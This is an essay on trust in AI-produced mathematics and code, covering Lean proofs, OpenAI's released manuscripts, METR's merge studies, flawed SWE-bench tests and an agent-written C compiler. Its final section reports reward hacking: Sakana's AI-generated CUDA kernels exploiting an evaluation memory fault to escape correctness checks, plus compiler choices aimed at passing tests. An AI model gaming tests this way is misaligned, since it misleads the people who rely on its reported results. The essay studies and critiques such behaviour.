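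Tymoczko illustrated the point with an imaginary Martian genius named Simon. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs, which other Martians check and admire. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long to print, saying only that he has verified them. The Martians are so used to him being right that they come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same logical form, and differs only in how good our reasons are for trusting the computer.

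Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, mathematicians had gained a new way of checking proofs, but their concept of proof had not changed. Ordinary mathematics had also never fully met Tymoczko's standard, which supports Teller's side. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, runs to thousands of pages in hundreds of articles, so anyone who relies on it trusts other people's reading. Kempe's proof also shows that a proof can be easy to survey and still be wrong.

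Teller is probably right about the concept of proof, but his reply does not answer the example of Simon. Anyone who accepts a result without following it needs a reason to trust whoever or whatever checked it. In 1976 the checker was a program written for a single problem, and few people had read it.

### How a proof assistant checks a theorem

Proof assistants give much better grounds for trust. A person or an AI system writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. The proof can come from any method, even one that nobody trusts, because the kernel checks only the steps themselves. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole four-colour theorem, including the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand, in Coq, the proof assistant used to verify the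 CompCert compiler.

Tymoczko could say that this is still an experiment with a machine. But many people use the same kernel for thousands of unrelated theorems, and some proof assistants have independently written kernels that can recheck a proof. An error would go unnoticed only if it were in all of them.

The kernel cannot tell whether the formal theorem is the one its author had in mind. Here is an example in Lean, the proof assistant that most AI companies use. Someone wants to prove that the prime numbers never end, so that for every number N there is a prime p greater than N:

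```
theorem primes_never_end (N : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → Nat.Prime p :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

The first line is the theorem and the second is the proof. The arrow means "if... then", so the theorem is only that for every N there is a p which is prime *if* it is greater than N. The number 0 always meets this condition, because it is never greater than N and so never has to be prime. The proof is correct, but the theorem is worthless. The same proof would work if "prime" were replaced with "even prime", although 2 is the only even prime. The theorem should have "and" instead of the arrow.

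A reader can spot this mistake in one line, but research theorems depend on long chains of definitions, any of which could be wrong. Even the four-colour theorem needs careful definitions. Two regions that touch only at a corner must not count as neighbours. Otherwise a pie cut into ten slices would need ten colours, because all the slices touch at the centre. Each region must also be in one piece. Checking such definitions takes an expert, but it is far less work than checking the proof.

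A result in Lean can also be misleading if the author leaves a gap in the proof by writing "sorry" or adds an unproved assumption as an axiom. These problems are easier to catch than a wrong definition, since Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on.

### Thurston on understanding

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, thought that people argued over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem because it did not help them understand why the theorem was true, and that the argument had little to do with whether the proof was right. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he argued that the purpose of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do this.

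Thurston's main evidence came from his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they had heard Thurston was cleaning it out. He thought plenty of interesting work remained, but his papers were hard for anyone outside a small group to learn from. In his next field he put more effort into explaining his ideas and building tools others could use, and many people joined him. No machine was involved in either case, and the theorems about foliations were correct.

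On the opposing view, a proven result is valuable even if no one follows its proof. Doron Zeilberger, who lists his computer as a co-author, has long argued that insisting on human comprehension holds mathematics back. In 1993, for example, Robertson, Seymour and Thomas proved a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a broader claim about colouring networks, by showing that it follows from the four-colour theorem. They needed only the fact that four colours suffice. Knowing whether a claim is true also saves people from spending years trying to prove something false.

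The two views are less opposed than they sound, since Thurston could accept all of these benefits. They differ on how much is missing when we know that something is true but not why, and on whether an explanation is likely to follow. Sometimes one does, as when Go players learned from programs that gave no reasons. For the four-colour theorem, progress towards an explanation has been slow, and the 1997 proof still gives no short reason why four colours are enough.

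### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

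Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports from the repository that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a slightly different figure from a company representative, who said that about half of the results lacked full verification. OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs could have problems, and called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers.

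Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting claims or a citation elsewhere. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Formal proof prevents this kind of error because the kernel would reject the step with the wrong sign.

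About 2 per cent of the manuscripts were withdrawn or revised in the first days. The share with errors could be much higher, because most of the manuscripts have probably had few readers. thezvi argues that the model must verify its work well, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. This is some evidence that the proofs of famous problems are correct, but little evidence for those of obscure ones. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

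Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. This matters for correctness as well as openness. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model really solved 340 of the 4,000 problems and wrongly accepted its own proof for 1 per cent of the rest. It would then report about 377 solutions, of which 37, or one in ten, would be false. If it wrongly accepted only one in a thousand, about 1 per cent of the reported solutions would be false. A reader of an unformalised manuscript therefore needs to know how many attempts there were and how often the model wrongly accepted its own proofs. Failures on other problems don't affect the reliability of a correctly stated formal proof.

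Formal proofs were also unevenly spread. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one was formally verified. He expects acceptance by mathematicians to take time. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first, which would at least have shown readers where to start.

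Even a formal proof can leave doubt about the paper that goes with it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and published a Lean proof with it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

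### Disputes that formal proof leaves open

Much of the criticism would have been the same if every manuscript had come with a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

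The same article reports that ChatGPT, running an older model, called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against the result, because an older model may reject a correct proof for being unfamiliar, much as commentators rejected move 37. A formal proof would be a far better test.

Readability matters most to people who share Thurston's view of what mathematics is for. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists had already signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted took a milder position. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group described publication as a first step towards human understanding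 and said that its own involvement did not validate the results.

Terence Tao described something close to Thurston's experience with foliations. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he says that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project has reached its potential. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. A correct proof does not ease this worry and may make it worse, because these efforts do the most damage when they succeed.

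Others were delighted with the results. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that a person who proved the new theorem, which is related to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, would get "an instant Fields Medal". The theorem is weaker than the full hypothesis, but thezvi notes that it is enough for many purposes, including a much better estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. If the theorem is true, those consequences hold whether or not anyone ever understands its proof.

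Practical usefulness is a separate matter. Another manuscript claims that the work needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as $n^{2.25}$, compared with a previous record of about $n^{2.37}$. Doubling n would then multiply the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Steven Strogatz of Cornell called the result particularly amazing. But the formula leaves out a constant factor, which can be so large that the method saves time only for tables bigger than anyone uses. According to thezvi, nobody had found a case where the method is faster in practice.

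Some results may answer questions that no person had asked. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain problems, because the problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. Infobae adds that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. A formal proof does not help people decide whether such a problem was worth solving.

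A formal proof also doesn't show who deserves credit for the ideas in it. In August OpenAI released ten results, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that each came with a formal proof. Scientific American found experts who said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

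## Is an AI that writes software like a compiler?

Anyone who wants a proof in Lean has to state the theorem exactly, but people who ask for software are seldom that precise. A developer may tell a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps) to "fix the login page" and get back a thousand lines of code. People who compare such agents to compilers think nobody needs to read them. Their argument depends on premise C4, that AI-written code relates to the request behind it as an object program relates to its source code.

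### The case for leaving code unread

In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) revises the advice he gave two years earlier, which was to review every line of AI-written code. He now expects every industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust that code. He admits that he helps build a tool that writes code, but his version of the argument is more careful than most.

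Part of the case for the comparison is historical. The Trail of Bits article reports that several developers at a conference in New York said programmers once resisted the language C because it gave them less control than machine instructions, and that the resistance to AI-written code is the same. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) adds that programmers became vastly more ambitious once compilers were reliable. But doubts about compilers in the 1950s, at least, were mainly about speed.

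The argument from scale is stronger. Osmani reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic, which develops Claude, merged about eight times as much code per day into a project's main copy as in 2024. At that rate, a team that used to spend an hour a day reading changes would need about eight hours.

People who accept this want to move review from the code to the specification and the tests, with machines doing more of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer examines nearly every change, though a person still approves each one. Engineers mark fewer than 1 per cent of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. The company also found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before release.

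The 1 per cent figure concerns false alarms, not missed bugs. The bugs behind the incidents had all got past whatever checks Anthropic used at the time, so catching a third of them shows that automated review is a useful addition. It doesn't show that automated review could replace people, because the sample leaves out every bug that people caught, and the automated reviewer might have missed some of those.

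Osmani himself raises another difficulty, that reviewers do more than find defects and better tests do little of that other work. In 2013, Microsoft researchers classified 570 code review comments and found that only 14 per cent were about defects. In the rest, reviewers taught colleagues, shared background, suggested better approaches or maintained the team's standards.

He thinks the pace of change in each industry will depend on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. *I still care about the code* (2025), from a series by staff of the consultancy Thoughtworks, opposes the comparison with compilers but recommends a similar test, which weighs how much damage a fault would do, how probable it is and how likely someone is to notice it. The article suggests that developers imagine being on call and consider when they would be happy to release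 a 5,000-line change. Its author would want to keep up with at least the test code. So the two sides may largely agree on how to treat a throwaway script or a payment system, even though they disagree about the comparison with compilers.

### Repeatability

The most common objection is that a compiler always gives the same output for the same input. *I still care about the code* makes this point, and Trail of Bits adds that a language model may write different code each time it receives the same request. Even with the randomness turned off, updating the model can change the result.

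The best reply is that a team only has to run the model once and store the code, which an ordinary compiler then turns into the same object program every time. New versions of compilers also produce different object programs from old versions, and few programmers mind, because the source program still means the same thing.

A short example shows why meaning matters more than repeatability. Suppose a school asks for "a function that returns a pupil's average mark", and a model might write either of these in Python, where None stands for a missing mark:

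```
def average(marks):                               # version A
    given = [m for m in marks if m is not None]
    return sum(given) / len(given)

def average(marks):                               # version B
    return sum(m or 0 for m in marks) / len(marks)
```

Version A leaves missing marks out of the average, and version B counts them as zero. For marks of 80, 60 and 70, both return 70. For 80, 60 and a missing mark, A returns 70 and B returns about 47. A is right if the pupil was ill, and B if the pupil never handed the work in. Both look correct, and both pass any test in which every pupil has all their marks.

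A model that always wrote version B would be perfectly repeatable, but a school that excuses illness would get wrong averages every time. If the request had said to leave out missing marks, a model could write different code on every run without harm, as long as the code followed that rule. The three models in Trail of Bits' translation test also agreed with one another, but all three missed the same case.

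Repeatability matters more for people who take the comparison literally and want to keep only the request. Suppose the school adds a sentence about how to print the averages and has the model write the program again. The school might get version B this year after getting version A last year, even though nobody changed the part of the request about marks. A programmer who edits one function and recompiles does not expect the meaning of the other functions to change.

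### Exact meaning

The school's problem is that its request has no exact meaning. A compiler has to satisfy semantic preservation, so its object program may do only what the meaning of the source program allows. One can try to write a similar condition for a request R. If Beh(C) is what the finished program C may do, Allowed(R) is everything the words of the request permit, and W is what the school actually wants, then

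$$\mathrm{Beh}(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Allowed}(R) \quad\text{does not imply}\quad \mathrm{Beh}(C) \subseteq W$$

because W is smaller than Allowed(R). Versions A and B both satisfy the condition on the left, but only one of them satisfies the condition on the right.

C also leaves some choices to the compiler, but a careful programmer can look them up in the language's definition and avoid relying on a particular choice. A request in English comes with no list of the choices it leaves open.

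A defender of the comparison can reply that the school should write a better request, or that the agent should ask. A test that expects 70 for the marks 80, 60 and missing would also rule out version B. But each of these depends on somebody having thought of missing marks. A reviewer could discover the problem by reading the code, where "m or 0" shows that the model has made a decision about them. The agent could also give the reviewer a plain list of such decisions, which would be quicker to read than the code if the list was complete.

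Compilers also fail to preserve some things that programmers want. A program that checks passwords should take the same time for every password, because otherwise an attacker can learn about the password by timing the program. Trail of Bits notes that most languages have no way to state this requirement, and that until recently there was no good way to make a compiler respect it. Programmers therefore wrote those parts by hand in machine-level code. This supports the defender to some extent, because people rely on compilers despite this gap. But the gap is narrow and specialists know about it, whereas nearly every request in English has gaps.

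Agents could also supply proofs, which Trail of Bits thinks people will need before they can stop reviewing code. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) shows that this is already possible for some programs. It describes Axon, a verified compiler that a coding agent generated in Lean. Testing still exposed defects in Axon, and the published materials include each defect and its fix. For most business software, writing an exact theorem to prove would be the harder job. The school, for example, would first have to decide how to treat missing marks.

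### The code that people keep

A programmer who finds a mistake in a compiled program corrects the source code, compiles it again and discards the old object program. Users of coding agents usually keep the generated code instead, and the next person or agent edits it. The original request may survive only in an old chat. In this respect, AI-written code has taken the place of source code, which programmers have always wanted to be able to read.

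The parallel might be closer if people kept the request and the tests, and an agent rewrote the program whenever either changed. But repeatability would again be a problem, because each new version could change behaviour that users depend on even though nobody specified it. The better reply is that agents will edit the code, so only they need to be able to read it. The evaluation organisation METR considers this possibility but thinks it somewhat unlikely that agents can do without documentation, tests and tidy code, since these seem useful to anyone working on a large project.

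### Trust built up over years

Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, grants that compilers have bugs and that very few people use a formally verified one. He thinks people can trust ordinary compilers because, after a bug report, developers find the fault in the compiler's source code, repair it and add a test that would fail if the fault came back. Nobody can do this with a language model, because no one knows how to find the internal settings that made it misread a request or how to correct only those.

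This objection holds for the model but not for the code it writes. If the school's program miscounts missing marks, a developer can find the faulty line, correct it and add a test, as with any other program. Eline accepts that language models will write some of the ordinary software that people maintain in this way.

But correcting the school's program does not stop the model from making the same mistake for the next school, whereas a correction to a compiler can benefit every program that its users compile afterwards. Companies also replace their models often, so people may be using a new model before they have long experience with the old one. Each AI-written program therefore needs more individual checking than a compiler's output does.

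### METR's studies of passing tests and merging

Two METR studies measured how often AI-written code that passes its tests would satisfy the people responsible for the project. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its changes passed the human-written tests 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers examined 15 of the changes by hand and judged none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and of those four, one got the main functionality wrong and all lacked adequate tests of their own.

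This study was small, and METR's own researchers judged the changes. METR (2026) improved on both points by recruiting four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes were attempts at 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding agents that contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets a description of a fault and the project's code from before a person repaired it. An automatic grader then runs tests that came with the human repair and that the agent never sees.

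The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, mixed in with the AI-written ones, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR used this figure to adjust the models' scores, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50.

After the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' acceptance scores were on average 24 points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. LeadDev's range of half to two-thirds matches METR's unadjusted figures. METR also estimated the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes if passing the tests counted as success, but about 8 minutes if a maintainer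 had to accept the change.

These maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human-written changes that their own projects had once merged, though on average they thought the human changes were 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable. Some rejections therefore reflect a particular reviewer's taste, which is a good reason not to treat a refusal to merge as proof of a fault, whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

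The reasons for rejection matter more here than the totals. The maintainers rejected changes because they did not fix the problem, because they broke something else, or because the code was poor, for example too long or out of line with the project's standards. When the maintainers read the code and found a bug that the tests had missed, they were not objecting to unfamiliar style.

The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

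Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so the percentages may well be out of date. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a change after comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is closing. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference either way.

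### Tests that accept only the reference answer

METR's result makes the tests look too lenient, but tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They concluded that serious faults in the tests or descriptions made 59.4 per cent of the problems extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person to solve.

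In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details of the human solution that the description did not mention. For example, one problem came from pylint, which checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task was to make the diagrams show the types that a programmer has declared. The person who solved it happened to write a new function named get_annotation, and the test file loads a function of that name. If a solution does the same work in a function with a different name, the file fails to load, none of its tests runs, and the solution scores zero even if its diagrams are correct.

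The tests' author was checking a particular change and could safely refer to its parts by name. This became a problem when other people used the tests to judge every possible solution, because a solution could then fail for not resembling the human one, which nobody had decided to require.

In another 18.8 per cent of the audited problems, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one. This is unfair to a model, but it is unrelated to whether the model's solution resembles the human one. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

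The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where one would expect bad tests to be more common. That is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full set of 500. In 49 of them, or about 10 per cent of the full set, the tests required details that the problem did not state. There may be more flawed problems among those that OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the share of flawed problems lower, at between 5 and 10 per cent.

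METR also asked its maintainers to look at some changes, from 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of those problems. That seems to conflict with the audit, but METR did not choose the sample at random, and with 27 problems the true rate could be as high as 19 per cent. A problem can also have an unfair test even if every solution that failed it was wrong.

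Strict tests reward a model for remembering the human answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined had seen some of the problems in training, since each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a new setting called edit_only that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. An equally good programmer who had never seen that version would probably have failed.

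OpenAI therefore recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are also broken. Some tests again required details that the task did not state, while others checked too little to catch an incomplete solution. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks that the best model passed must make up at least a tenth of the whole set.

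### A C compiler written by agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment that shows what thorough tests can achieve and what they leave out. In early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. They worked for two weeks, mostly without supervision, and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000.

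Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent will solve the wrong problem if its tests are wrong. When the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, he used the compiler GCC as a reference. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result worked, the fault was outside that selection. If it failed, the program could switch more files back to GCC to narrow the search. Nobody had to read the new compiler's code to do this.

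The finished compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites and could build Linux for three types of processor. It relied on GCC to compile the code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output for that stage took up more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.

Other people soon found problems the tests had not covered. According to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a user reported within hours of release that the compiler could not handle the simplest example in its own instructions on a fresh installation of two common systems. It looked for standard files in the wrong place. Like GCC, it accepted the usual options for producing faster programs, but it ignored them, so its output was the same whichever option the user chose. The programs it produced also lacked the internal names that people need to trace a fault.

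The blogger also compiled the database program SQLite. The resulting program gave the right answers, but it took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run a set of operations that took about 10 seconds in a version compiled by GCC with optimisations off. Nearly all of that time went on one query, which ran about 158,000 times slower. Without that query, the program would have been roughly 12 times slower.

The blogger's explanation does not account for how slow the query was. He describes about a billion steps, each about four times slower, and a further slowdown of two or three times from poor use of the processor's fast memory. Together these would make the query about 12 times slower, not 158,000. GCC's version also took only 0.047 seconds, far too little time for a billion steps. The two versions probably ran the query by different methods, perhaps because of an error in the compiled program. A test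 that compares only the answers would not detect this difference.

The compiler did much better on other programs. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran tested it on a program that simulates a simple computer, and found that its version ran 12 per cent faster than the one GCC produced with optimisations off, but 2.76 times slower than the one GCC produced with them on. Carlini had described the new compiler's output as less efficient than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations off, which was not true of this program.

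Regehr, who helped create the random testing program Csmith, looked for cases where the compiler silently produced wrong code. One bug involved shortening a calculation from 64 bits to 32. The same 32 bits can represent -1 or 4,294,967,295, depending on whether the program allows negative numbers, and the compiler sometimes used the wrong reading. After 11 bug fixes, the compiler produced no wrong code for about 200,000 random programs each from Csmith and another generator. This result is impressive, although a compiler that does less to speed up programs also has fewer places for bugs. It also shows that developers can do for an AI-written compiler much of what Eline says they do for ordinary ones.

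The compiler's own code looked familiar to experts. Lattner, who helped build the C compiler Clang, found a textbook design, strongly influenced by existing compilers, with nothing new in it. He compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he thought several of the design choices were aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem, and he doubted that the compiler would work well far beyond those tests. A reviewer who checked only for strange designs would have missed these serious weaknesses.

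Newer models have probably overcome some of these limits. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. If progress has continued at a similar rate, the slow output and the missing early stage are poor guides to what agents can do now.

### How hard the code is to change

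The METR studies also give some measurements of maintainability. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 changes ready to merge. For the four that had passed their tests, the average was 26 minutes and the minimum was 15. The people who originally did the tasks took 1.3 hours on average, so finishing a change that had passed its tests would take about a third as long. METR calls these estimates very rough.

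One function in the study, which cuts out part of a text, shows the kind of problem a maintainer has to deal with. METR prints the human and AI versions side by side. The AI version counts the characters by adding one to the number of breaks between them, then checks whether the count is zero, which is impossible because the count is always at least one. The check does no harm, because the function still returns the right answer for an empty text by another route. But anyone who later changes the function has to work out whether the check matters, and no test of the function's output would flag it.

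Both projects in that study had exceptionally high standards, and the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now old. A reviewer's opinion is also an indirect measure of maintainability. A direct test would have other programmers change the code months later and compare how long they took and how many new faults they introduced.

The C compiler comes closer to such a test, because the agents kept changing a program they had written themselves. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting changes that broke existing code, but still found that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do. He tried hard to fix several remaining faults but only partly succeeded, because fixes and new features kept breaking things that had worked.

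The agents' trouble suggests that well-organised code helps them too. Each agent started with no memory of the project, so Carlini told them to keep detailed notes for later agents. They often duplicated existing functions, so he assigned one agent to merge the copies. Another criticised and reorganised the design, and a third wrote documentation. Lattner likewise expects well-documented systems to become much easier for AI to extend, and badly structured ones to become confusing faster than before. Newer models may handle larger programs before their changes start to break things, but programs will also grow as agents keep extending them.

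## Solutions that pass the test but miss the purpose

Faulty tests can let a solver get a high score without solving any problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what people meant it to capture. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes it as improving on a substitute for the real objective while performance on the real objective stays the same or gets worse. GenProg's empty list is a clear example, but other cases are harder to classify.

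### Thompson's tone detector

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit on a chip whose wiring software can change. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. He used one corner of the chip, with 100 cells that each perform a simple logical operation and connect to their neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. It had no clock, and a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, at least 20,000 times faster than either tone repeats. Many people thought the task impossible.

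Thompson began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and calculated

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{10}\,\Bigl|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\Bigr|$$

Here $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst t, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the bursts at 1 and 10 kHz. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ correct a fault in the measure. When both were 1, small measurement effects raised the scores of useless circuits that copied the input to the output, and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson set the constants so that such circuits scored zero.

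The best configurations produced the next generation, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, or roughly two weeks, the output looked perfect.

Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding them at constant values and checking whether performance fell. Only 32 of the 100 were needed. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so they should not have been able to affect it. Yet holding one of them constant badly reduced the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, but he did not establish which.

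The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution, the chip had stayed within five degrees of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated it to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, the output sometimes dropped to 0 when it should have stayed at 5 volts. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output sometimes rose to 5 volts when it should have stayed at 0.

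Thompson then loaded the final population of configurations onto a different part of the same chip. The previous best configuration lost about 7 per cent of its score, though another was almost perfect there. A further 100 generations, about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. Thompson expected more trouble on a second chip, since no two chips are exactly alike, but this paper does not include that test.

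The test always used the same part of the chip, and the temperature varied only by accident, so the scoring did not penalize circuits for relying on a particular location or temperature. Human designers usually avoid this problem by using a clock and treating every signal as either 0 or 1. These conventions leave some of the silicon's capabilities unused, but they let one design work on any chip of the same model. This supports N2, the premise that experienced people meet many unstated requirements by habit.

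Rather than return to conventional design, Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The test would then include the missing requirement, and the circuit still wouldn't have to resemble a human design.

### Sakana's fast programs

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write programs for graphics processors, which do most of the calculation in modern AI. These programs, called kernels, used CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors, and were meant to replace operations in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. The system compared each kernel's results with PyTorch's, timed the kernels whose results matched, and gave the models some of the fastest as examples for the next round.

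Lange, Prasad and colleagues reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) that the best kernels at least matched PyTorch's speed on 186 of 250 operations. The median speed-up among those was 1.52 times, but a few operations ran at least 50 times as fast. Sakana AI advertised gains of 10 to 100 times for common operations, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company had already discarded some early results after catching kernels that reused answers from a previous PyTorch run.

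Other people soon had trouble reproducing the gains. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle error in the code and said that the wildly different results from Sakana's two benchmark runs should have made the company "stop and think". A Twitter user called main_horse helped identify a memory fault in the evaluation program that let some kernels escape the correctness check. Import AI (2025) said the system had in effect graded its own work.

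Within days Sakana admitted the fault, apologised and said the system could exploit other weaknesses in the tasks. The company tightened the evaluation and promised to revise its results. The corrected paper says that kernels escaped the check in "a small percentage of cases".

Even a small percentage of invalid programs can do a lot of damage when a system keeps only the fastest program for each operation. Sakana's archive contains 30,615 kernels, or about 122 per operation. Suppose, for illustration, that one kernel in a thousand passes the check without doing the calculation. About 11 per cent of operations would then have at least one such kernel, and it would often be selected because skipping the calculation is very fast.

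Averages can make this worse because a few false speed-ups can inflate them. In September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported an average speed-up of 3.13 times for a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. Excluding tasks with known loopholes reduced the average to 1.49 times. If the average is an ordinary mean, seven false speed-ups of 50 times would account for the difference. The lower figure fits the estimate of Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, who told Nikkei Asia that the real gains would be closer to 10 to 100 per cent, according to Techmeme.

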